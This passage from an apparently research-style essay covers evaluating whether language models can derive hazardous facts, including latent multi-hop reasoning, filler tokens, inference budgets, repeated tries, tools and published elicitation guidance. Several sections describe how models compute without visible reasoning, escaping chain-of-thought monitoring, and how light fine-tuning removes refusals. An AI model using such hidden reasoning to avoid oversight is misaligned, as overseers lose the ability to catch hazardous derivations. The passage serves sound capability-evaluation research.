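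This means testing each premise separately, preferably in a new conversation so that one answer can't serve as a hint for the next. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a statement was true and offered the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". They measured the model's confidence by the probability of each answer, adjusted using statements whose truth they had already established. When Wang, Niu and colleagues made a similar correction to one model, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.144 to 0.062.

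The rule that links the premises to the conclusion also needs a test. *Entailer* (2022), a system that answers questions by building chains of reasoning, separately scores whether it accepts a premise and whether it accepts that the premises lead to the conclusion. A model might correctly name the same man as Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, yet not accept that this makes Wyatt her child.

Wang, Niu and colleagues rate a route's strength by the fact on it that the model knows least well. Suppose a route needs three premises, which a model gets right 95%, 90% and 40% of the time. It can get all three right at most 40% of the time, or about 34% if its errors are independent. The third premise deserves most of the evaluator's effort, since a better prompt there could change the result, while perfect scores on the other two would barely matter. This no longer holds if the budget includes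 a search engine that can find the third premise.

A weak premise closes only the routes that need it. Suppose Camila also has a daughter, Zoe, and the model knows that Wyatt's sister is Zoe. Another of Wu and colleagues' rules then implies that Wyatt is Camila's child, without any mention of Xavier. If the two routes are independent and each has a 0.5 chance of being open, the chance that both are closed is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance that at least one is open is 0.75. Even when each route is unlikely to be open, it can be likely that at least one is. With ten independent routes that each have a 0.1 chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is about 0.65.

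This calculation overstates the risk when routes share premises, as real routes often do. If two routes depend on the same doubtful fact and the model is certain of everything else, either both routes work or neither does, so the chance stays at 0.5.

When there are many routes, it is quicker to look for a cut, which is a set of facts that includes at least one from every route. Wang, Niu and colleagues compute the cut whose removal would harm the model least, then try to remove it. An evaluator can instead test whether the model knows the facts in the cut. If it knows none of them, it can't use any of the listed routes, and the evaluator doesn't need to test the other premises. In the family example, the identities of Wyatt's father and sister would form a cut, because a model that knew neither couldn't use either route.

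This works only for routes on the list. Wang, Niu and colleagues searched for routes to facts about characters in the Harry Potter books by asking each of two models about related characters and looking for further names in its internal activity. The search found 1,376 valid routes in one model, compared with 2,794 from a map of relationships drawn from the books, and 2,618 in the other, compared with 3,197. But it found at least one route for 93% of the targets in the first model and 96% in the second. They had chosen the 100 targets with the most known routes for each model, so coverage would probably be worse for an obscure fact.

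A model that passes the test for every premise may still fail to reach the target. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had a strong model divide 354 maths problems into steps, then tested six other models on the steps and on the whole problems. A model passed a step or a problem if it answered correctly at least once in eight tries. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, it solved every listed step separately but never the whole problem, even when given the steps and their correct answers. The range fell to 24–37% after they removed problems with suspected marking errors. These shares are high partly because they had selected problems on which a small model showed this pattern. They had also left the final joining step off the list, because its answer was the answer to the whole problem. A list of premises also omits the step that joins them,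 so the evaluator must always test the target itself.

Step-by-step tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines tests in which Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided tasks for AI agents into milestones, started the agent from a prepared position at each one, and then estimated its chance of completing the whole task. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each milestone. The upper estimate of their chance of completing the whole task was less than one in 2,700. However, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that such estimates can be lower than the success rate on the whole task. This may be because an agent working through the whole task can bypass a milestone that the evaluator thought it had to pass.

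### Where the rules run out

The family rule doesn't always hold. Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, in which case both premises would be true but Camila would be Wyatt's stepmother. The rule works only with the unstated premise that Camila is the mother of all Xavier's children.

In most scientific inference, the premises support the conclusion without entailing it. Wei and colleagues point out that a model made to forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano could infer it from the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The inference is reasonable, but meteorites also form craters, so the premises don't entail the conclusion. They also describe someone trying to work out who runs a company from reports of who signs its decisions and attends its board meetings. Each report makes the answer more likely but doesn't prove it. A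 system of strict rules can't represent this partial support, so it has to treat each clue as proof or ignore it.

No one can list all the rules, either. In a sample of 100 steps from the school science trees, Dalvi and colleagues found that about a third depended on a rule specific to the subject. Researchers in a specialised field use many more such rules, some of which they may never have put into words. Triplets are also a poor way to record conditions. "Water boils at 100°C" fits the format easily, but the condition that this holds at sea-level pressure does not.

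Wei and colleagues used a language model as a judge instead of fixed rules. They gave the judge a set of related facts, with the tested model's confidence in each, and asked it to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly the facts supported the target. On 50 targets, its ratings agreed well with those of three doctoral students. Where they differed, the students had often missed routes to the target in collections of 50 to 100 facts, while the judge had sometimes missed a conclusion that took several steps. Facts that the tested model held with little confidence still helped the judge infer the target, so an evaluator who discards every doubtful premise may miss a usable route.

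This approach handles uncertain inference better, but it doesn't make the list complete. Wei and colleagues took their candidate facts from a public database, which they acknowledged was an imperfect guide to a model's knowledge, and followed routes for at most three steps. Experts who write lists by hand also leave gaps, because they tend to omit whatever seems obvious to them. Dalvi and colleagues told their annotators to include everything a young child would need to know, and let them add facts missing from the supplied collection. An evaluator could similarly ask someone outside the field to follow the list and note every point where they get stuck.

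An evaluator can use an incomplete list of routes to decide where to test, even if the list can't settle what a model is able to derive. If the model reaches the target by any listed route, that is enough to show it can derive the fact. If it fails on every listed route, it may still have another one. The list therefore gives much stronger support to a finding that the model can derive the fact than to a finding that it can't. If the model reaches the target by an unexpected route, the evaluator adds that route to the list and tests it too.

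### When the list is itself hazardous

A good list for a real weapon would be dangerous because it would contain the useful facts from a large literature, in order, and show how to combine them. This may be partly why reviewers withheld the Nth Country Experiment's bibliography. The test results could be dangerous too, because a report that a model lacks only one premise would show an attacker what to look up.

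Evaluators can avoid this by using a harmless proxy, as WMDP does. For derivations, the proxy should also resemble the real target in structure. Success on the Tesla question, which needs two well-known facts and a simple chain, is weak evidence that a model could derive a hazardous fact that needs five obscure premises and two uncertain inferences.

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes a more demanding proxy. It tests whether models can rediscover 20 well-known algorithms after unlearning them. One is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network. There were 9 algorithms that none of the three models recovered without a hint, but more detailed hints raised the success rate. These results can show an evaluator how much supplying a missing idea helps. Their implications for biology or chemistry are less clear, because a programmer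 can check a proposed algorithm by running it, while a claim about an organism may take weeks of laboratory work to check. The unlearning may also have been incomplete, so some successes may have depended partly on remaining knowledge of the algorithms.

Restricted access avoids the problem of resemblance, because a small group of trusted specialists can test the real premises and keep the list secret. However, fewer people then look for missing routes, and the students in Wei and colleagues' comparison missed some even when they had all the facts. Outsiders also can't check whether the specialists chose the right target or overlooked an easier way to reach it. The developer could publish the number of premises and routes, the forms of the rules and the budget for each test, but readers would still have to trust the specialists about the contents.

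The two methods can support each other. The specialists could run the real list and a harmless proxy on the same models and publish only how closely the results agreed. Li and colleagues similarly checked WMDP against private questions, but their check covered only separate facts. A comparison for derivations would need proxies with the same number of steps and equally obscure premises as the real targets. It would also need enough models of different strengths to show whether success on one kind of target predicts success on the other.

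## Testing whether the model joins facts without written reasoning

In WMDP's standard procedure, the model chooses a letter before it has written anything. Lucky guesses aside, it can then answer a question like the one about Tesla only if it has stored the answer or is capable of unwritten composition, which means joining two or more facts in an immediate answer. An evaluator can test for this with three questions, each in a new conversation:

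1. At what age did Nikola Tesla die?
2. What element has atomic number 86?
3. What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?

The model must answer the two premise questions and the combined question immediately, without writing out its reasoning. If it gets only the combined question wrong, it has both premises but hasn't joined them. The premise questions need the same restriction because a premise that the model can reach only by writing can't help it answer the combined question immediately.

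Researchers call the third question a two-hop question because its answer is two steps from Tesla, and they call the middle value, here 86, the bridge. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) does not allow the model to write the bridge before its answer. The paper also warns against questions that a model can answer from only part of the wording, since the model may have memorised a connection between that part and the answer.

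### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model answers two separate questions correctly but gets the question that combines them wrong. They called this the compositionality gap and found it throughout the GPT-3 family with questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the gap in newer models.

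The size of the gap depends on which questions the evaluator counts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The model knew both premises for 1,029 two-hop questions, of which it got 609 right and 420 wrong. It got another 301 wrong while lacking at least one premise. The gap is therefore 41% of the questions for which it knew both premises, but 32% of all 1,330. The first figure is the better measure of how well a model joins facts, because the second can shrink when a model simply knows less. Calculated the first way, the gap rises to 59% for both three-hop and four-hop questions.

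Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops inside the model. One of their 45,595 prompts asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", so the bridge was Stevie Wonder. For the first hop, they checked whether the model's internal activity pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the prompt named "Superstition" than when it named another song, such as "Thriller". It did in about 70% of cases. For the second hop, they strengthened this signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both happened in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

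Larger versions of Llama 2 did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues thought this might indicate a fundamental limit in how developers build or train such models. Later results make a fixed limit look unlikely.

### Joining invented facts

A model that correctly answers a two-hop question about real people may have seen the answer in its training data. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training also included the two-hop answers, so the models had practice at the task. The researchers then tested the models on 243 other pairs, for which the training had included only the individual facts.

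The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they did well if they could write out the steps.

The result changed when only the first fact was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across many such questions, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but correctly answered only about 20% of the questions that required both. If it had combined every pair of facts it could recall, it would have scored about 64%. It could also combine two invented facts, at least sometimes, if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

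An evaluator who relied only on invented facts could badly underestimate a model. Invented facts are useful as harmless proxies because no model can have stored the answers beforehand, but a model may fail to join facts it learned in a short round of further training and still be able to join those it learned in the ordinary way.

### Greenblatt's dataset

Greenblatt's dataset, which includes the Tesla question, uses facts that models already know. The first hop in each question has a whole number as its answer, such as an atomic number, an age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The next hop uses that number to identify an element, a state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an award in a particular year. A further hop might ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

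He tried to choose facts unrelated enough that a model was unlikely to have memorised the combination. Each type of question also had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score less than 5%. He avoided phrases that practically name the bridge, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson, because getting from one to the other hardly counts as a hop.

GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Two later models did much better, particularly when Greenblatt added filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer.

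| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Every model he tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models weren't always better. Opus 4.5, for example, did worse than Opus 4.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply himself and showed it 20 solved examples. He marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup may have lowered the scores, or raised them if Gemini sometimes reasoned and the service relaying its responses left the reasoning out. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning caused a significant overestimate at a little under 10%. He gave two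 reasons for thinking it unlikely: hidden reasoning should also have helped with four-hop questions, where Gemini did poorly, and he had limited responses to 20 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes).

The number of sequential steps seems to matter more than the number of facts. In a related test, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death. It got only 7.3% right when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. A model can look up two numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. When evaluators list the premises for a target, they should therefore also note which steps depend on the results of others.

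### What filler does

A model does a round of computation for every token it reads, so filler gives it more computation without adding any reasoning a person could read. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when they replaced a model's written reasoning with dots. Pfau and colleagues later got small models to use filler, but only after special training. The models in Greenblatt's test benefited from filler without such training, and repeating the question several times helped about as much.

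Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, and from 61% to 70% on questions such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. It improved only from 21% to 24% when it had to add two numbers it had to recall. Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters helped about equally. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question didn't help. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on the letter questions and nothing on addition.

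Brauer and colleagues also read the models' internal activity while the models processed the dots. On questions about the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared early in the dots, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, usually both numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to combine them.

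To check whether the model's internal activity at the dots affected its answer, the researchers copied that activity from the dots of one question into those of another. In one experiment, the model then gave the answer to the first question in about 13% of cases. The researchers could also recover the intermediate values from the internal activity alone in 82–94% of cases, although they had chosen tasks where these values were clear, such as numbers and names.

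An evaluator who forbids written reasoning therefore still has to decide whether to allow filler. The budget should normally include it, since a user can add a row of dots with almost no effort. The model may also be able to write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to do this, and it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it counted to 25 before answering.

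### Newer models

In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written questions. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any response. Four of the questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. All four questions involved the same inventor, who has a capital city's airport named after him, but each identified the city in a different way.

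| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The only premise the last question adds to the previous one is that Einstein was born in Ulm. Astra can almost certainly recall this fact, yet its score fell from 62% to 20%. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 50 attempts.

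Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, some of them involving fairly rare facts, while Sol manages two or three. The comparison was small and informal, and a model may sometimes reach an answer without taking every step. Even so, Greenblatt's finding that models were near chance on four hops no longer seems reliable for the strongest models.

### Why known premises fail to combine

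A language model processes text through a stack of layers, from lowest to highest. To answer the Tesla question immediately, the model has to produce 86 in one layer before a higher layer can use it to find radon. If the model stores the fact about element 86 only in its lower layers, it may produce 86 too late to use that fact.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) investigated this explanation. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the bridge appeared in early layers and the second hop took place in later ones. Copying the model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers. The models had the information needed for those answers but hadn't been able to use it in time.

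Layer order can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues trained a model to store the first of two invented facts in lower layers and the second in higher ones, and it still couldn't join them. They suggested that a model may represent the bridge in one form when it is about to output it, while looking up the next fact requires another.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training a small eight-layer model from scratch on symbolic facts. The model saw every fact on its own but only some of them in two-hop questions. It learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second hop in a training question, though this took longer if it had seen the first fact only on its own. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long it trained.

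Zhang and colleagues traced this failure to the upper layers. When the model answers a single question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore don't learn to look up that fact from a bridge, as a two-hop question requires. This may also explain why Llama 3 8B could join an invented fact to a natural one. Ordinary training text probably uses facts about Scala in many combinations, whereas the models in the fully invented test had been trained on the second facts only in isolation. If this is also true of large models, they may have trouble using an isolated fact from a specialist paper as a second hop, even if they recall it perfectly when asked directly.

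One remedy is a looped model, which runs the same layers more than once and so can look up the second fact on a later pass. Zhang and colleagues found that looping solved the problem in their small model. Subramani suspects that Astra's improvement comes from a looped design and is unconvinced by OpenAI's explanation that the model is simply more intelligent. Sebastian Raschka, who examined the press report of such a design, cautions that the journalist may have misunderstood or meant some other technique. He adds that looping wouldn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning, and that a larger model could also do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

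Liu and colleagues read the internal states of two small models and found that on longer, four-hop questions, the final answer could appear in lower layers than the first bridge. They didn't see this reversal on two-hop questions, so their results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many related facts at once and the upper layers select among them. In their account, a model that knows every premise can fail because the combined question doesn't activate a later fact strongly enough, or because the upper layers don't select the answer.

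### Reading the result

A wrong immediate answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the target fact. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of Greenblatt's single questions correctly, and 96.8% of his combined questions when it could reason in writing. When it had to answer two-hop questions immediately, it scored below the 31% that Opus 4 reached with filler. An evaluator who relied on the immediate answers would have concluded that Opus 4.5 lacked most of the target facts, even though a user could have obtained nearly all of them by letting it reason in writing.

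If the model fails but knows each premise, better prompts for the premises are unlikely to help much, and the next test should let it combine them in written reasoning. Researchers with access to the weights may also be able to see whether the intermediate fact connecting the premises appeared inside the model, as Brauer and colleagues did.

A correct immediate answer is more serious because, if the evaluator has ruled out guessing and recall of a stored answer, it shows that the model can produce the target without visible steps. A developer who reads the model's reasoning to catch hazardous derivations would find none, and limiting the length of that reasoning wouldn't prevent the answer. The developer could still check the answer before it reached the user.

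## Testing with written reasoning, repeated attempts and tools

Immediate answers can miss most of what a user could get from a model, so the evaluator should allow more written reasoning, attempts and tool use in stages, and record the stage at which the model first produces the target fact.

The table lists seven budgets, from strictest to most generous. Success under a more generous budget is better evidence of what a determined user could obtain, but weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

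| Budget | What a success shows | When the help supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | The model can produce the fact with no visible steps | The question names the bridge or offers the answer as an option |
| Written reasoning | Anyone who lets the model write a few lines can get the fact | The prompt sets out the steps |
| Longer reasoning | A user who pays for more text can get the fact | Prompts to continue hint that the last answer was wrong |
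| Many tries | The fact appears somewhere among the model's answers | The evaluator uses the answer key to pick it out |
| Search and software tools | The model and these tools together can reach the fact | A page that the model finds states it |
| Further training | Someone able to retrain the model can get the fact | The training examples contain the fact or its derivation |
| Human help | This person and the model together can reach the fact | The person contributes something a real user wouldn't know |

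For a release decision, it is often quickest to test the model first with the most written reasoning, attempts and tools a real misuser could have. A model that fails under those conditions will usually fail with less. If it succeeds, testing it with less shows how little help it needs.

### Written reasoning and long derivations

A correct answer after written reasoning shows that a user can get the fact by letting the model write before it answers. It doesn't prove that the model derived the fact, because writing can also help a model recall a stored answer.

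The wording of the prompt affects what the test measures. "Work through this before you answer" leaves the model to find the steps, while "First find Tesla's age at death, then find the element with that number" supplies them. Supplying the steps makes little difference with two famous facts, but with five obscure ones, finding the steps may be most of the difficulty. An evaluator who supplies them can claim only that the model can carry out a derivation that the user already knows how to set up.

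Longer derivations give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a derivation has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all five right is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. If the model can also check each step and retry it once when it was wrong, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The chance of getting all five right then rises to 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%.

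The check in that example catches every error. If it catches only half of them, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time, and the benefit is much smaller:

| Steps | No checking | Check catches half the errors | Check catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 32% | 82% |

The steps in a real derivation are often not independent. Suppose a model misunderstands a technical term in 10% of its runs, the term matters in all five steps, and the model makes no other mistakes. Each step is right 90% of the time, and so is the whole derivation, because the errors all fall in the same runs. If the errors never coincided, each step would fail in a different 10% of the runs, and the derivation would succeed only 50% of the time. If an evaluator knows only that the model gets each step right 90% of the time, the overall success rate could be anywhere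 from 50% to 90%.

The benefit of retrying also depends on the attempts being independent. A model that has wrongly stored Tesla's age at death as 87 will probably write 87 again on the second try. If all its errors are like this, retrying adds nothing and the figure stays at 59%. But a later step can expose an earlier mistake. A model that arrives at atomic number 186 can tell that something went wrong, because chemists know of no such element, and it can go back. The multiplication is useful for planning a test, but the evaluator has to run the whole derivation to learn how often it succeeds.

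### What longer reasoning adds

*LLM Complexity* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect of reasoning length that takes little compute. The model writes out its reasoning once, using up to 16,000 tokens. The researchers cut this reasoning off at various points, starting at 1,000 tokens, and ask the model to answer from what it has written so far. Because all the answers come from the same reasoning, random variation between separate runs doesn't affect the comparison. However, a model told in advance to be brief might do better than one cut off in the middle.

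The clearest recent measurements from dangerous-capability tests concern attacks on computer systems. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and software summarised the earlier work so that the model could continue. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

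Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size required twice the budget increase of the one before. The average run at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and that the result may not hold outside cybersecurity.

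AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, measures the effect by task length. It estimates the longest task a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the strongest models tested, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Models use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on hour-long tasks, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The same may be true of long derivations, but AISI has found this pattern only in cybersecurity and software engineering.

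Results in other subjects are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran each model ten times on every task, five with feedback on its answers and five without. The table shows the average gain in percentage points when they raised the inference budget from the top of its usual range.

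| Benchmark | Subject | Usual tokens | Raised to | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

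The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or that the marking or the test setup may have hidden any improvement.

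If missing knowledge explains the HealthBench results, questions about some hazardous facts may show the same pattern. A model that has never learned Tesla's age at death won't find it by thinking for longer. On the study's two cybersecurity tests, most models were still improving at the limit, but the study didn't test hazardous chemistry or biology. Evaluators in those fields can't assume either pattern, so they have to measure how performance changes with extra computation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the benefit of extra computation depends on the task and on how the model searches for and verifies answers.

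### Repeated tries and the problem of choosing

If a model gets a question right with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries is right is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. A model that is right only 5% of the time looks safe on a single try, but its chance of at least one right answer in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%.

This calculation can mislead when the 5% is an average over many questions. The model may always get one question in twenty right and the other nineteen wrong, so 50 tries would be no better than one. Tries within one conversation are also far from independent. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam without telling them whether the answers were right, 98% of runs ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Starting a new conversation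 for each try avoids some of this repetition.

The 92% is the chance that the right answer appears among the 50. Someone must still recognise that answer to use it. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers from this model, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The checker accepts 45 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 32% chance of being right. In a batch of 50, the checker would accept about seven answers, of which about two would be right.

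The main problem is wrong answers that the checker accepts. For an accepted answer to have a 90% chance of being right, the checker could accept only about one in every 190 wrong answers. A second check that errs independently of the first would raise that chance from 32% to 81%, but asking the same model to check again may simply repeat its mistake. Choosing the most common answer works if the wrong answers are scattered, but fails if the model gives the same wrong answer most often, as may happen with a popular misconception.

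AISI found that extra computation helps most in fields where a model can check its own work. In a direct test of feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, but only 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain depends on someone picking the best submission. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

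Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it information. On a four-option question, ruling out three options reveals the answer. An evaluator should allow this feedback only if a real user could provide it, for example by running code.

Many reports use pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k tries is right. In the same study, one long run scored 41.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, and splitting the token budget across ten separate runs raised the score to 60.6% on this measure. On FrontierMath the average gain was under three points, and three of the newer models did better with one long run. A high pass@k shows that a user with a perfect way to check answers would succeed. The working definition of possession is stricter because it counts only the answer that the model or the user picks.

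Evaluators can also report the cost per success, which Irregular proposes calculating by dividing the total cost of all tries by the number of successes. At AISI's average of $10 a run, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success, which most misusers could afford. However, the checker described above would accept about two wrong answers for every right one, and acting on a wrong answer might cost far more than running the model.

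### Search and software tools

If a model reaches the target fact with a search engine, the evaluator should report that the two together can reach it. The result is much weaker evidence that the model can infer the fact if a page states it outright.

*Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) suggests that information matters more than computation for strong models. The study measured how much extra computation and extra information helped six models at difficult points in their tasks. The benefit of extra computation fell from 0.131 for the weakest model to 0.010 and 0.007 for GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.5, too little to distinguish from zero. At the points where all six models did badly, extra information helped every model, with an effect of between 0.12 and 0.25. An evaluator who gives a strong model only more computation may therefore miss what it could do with another document.

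One solution is to give the model a fixed collection of documents that includes the premises but not the target. The evaluator can search the collection for the target beforehand, which is impossible with the whole internet. Both software and experts should search it, since a passage can reveal the target in different words. If the model can use the open internet, the evaluator should record every page the model visits and count a correct answer as reading, not inference, if one of those pages states it.

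Software tools raise fewer problems. A calculator makes 37 × 48 trivial without giving the model any information about the question, and it doesn't help factor the 617-digit number. But a specialised program or database may contain part of the derivation. For example, a program that returns an element's name from its atomic number supplies the second premise of the Tesla question.

### Further training and human help

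Evaluators should distinguish training that gets a model to use knowledge it already has from training that teaches it something new. If a few hundred examples of polite, complete answers on unrelated subjects stop a model from refusing, they haven't taught it anything about the target. Training on textbooks in the subject may add premises the model lacked. The evaluation then shows what someone could turn the model into, which matters if the developer publishes the weights or an attacker steals them. Training on the target fact itself gives the model the answer.

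Failure after training is weaker evidence, because training a model on human demonstrations might not bring out its best performance. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses ordinary reasons for this. The model might do better with a strategy no human would use, or it might need many more examples than the evaluator has.

A human helper can give away the answer without meaning to. In the Tesla question, the hint "try breaking the problem into parts" reveals very little, but "he died at 86" supplies one of the premises. "It's a noble gas" supplies neither premise but narrows 118 elements to seven, so a random guess among them would be right one time in seven. The evaluator can write the hints in advance, from vague to specific, and report the first one that led to a success.

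The right amount of help depends on whom the helper represents. An experienced chemist would know many premises that a student wouldn't, and can also recognise promising lines of reasoning and steer the model away from bad ones. Success with such a helper shows that a chemist could reach the fact with the model. The evaluator would need to test the chemist alone to learn how much the model contributed.

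### What the published guidance asks for

Published guidance calls for a serious effort but leaves the size of the budget largely to the evaluator. METR (2024), an AI evaluation organisation, offers example guidelines for testing how well models act autonomously. It recommends measuring what models can do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". At a minimum, it says, the model should be able to do "chain-of-thought reasoning, use the command line and see the resulting output". METR also recommends basic further training so that the model follows instructions and uses its tools. It describes the guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

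METR divides failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a software bug, have easy fixes that work for nearly all tasks, and the evaluator should correct them even during the final test. Real failures have no obvious fix, and the evaluator should try to reduce them on practice tasks but leave any that occur in the final test uncorrected. Tradeoffs are failures where an easy fix for one task may cause problems on others. The evaluator can correct these during the final test or deal with them beforehand on the practice tasks.

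The distinction also applies to missing facts. If a model doesn't know today's date, the evaluator can supply it, because the same line could go into every prompt. But if the model fails because it lacks a fact or hint that matters only for a particular task, METR counts the failure as real. By this rule, an evaluator who tells the model Tesla's age has supplied part of the answer. The rule suits a test of what the model can do alone, but it is too strict if the person likely to misuse the model would already know the missing fact.

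AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) suggests tools such as "a command line, a Python interpreter, or the internet". Evaluators can also generate several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI compares capabilities with "the skills, knowledge, and resources available to different types of malicious actors". These actors differ in how well they can write prompts and judge answers, and in how much computing they can pay for. The post doesn't set a budget for each type.

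Developers of the most advanced models can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that their risk assessments should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, "the computing resources available at inference time" (while the model is producing answers). They also commit to running lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, which they may define by the amount of such computing.

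An appendix covers elicitation in more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes it as requiring signatories to use methods that "match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context". Its examples include adjusting computation, tools, further training and prompts. This is the clearest requirement to match the misuser's resources, but the developer still has to decide who the likely misusers are and what resources they have.

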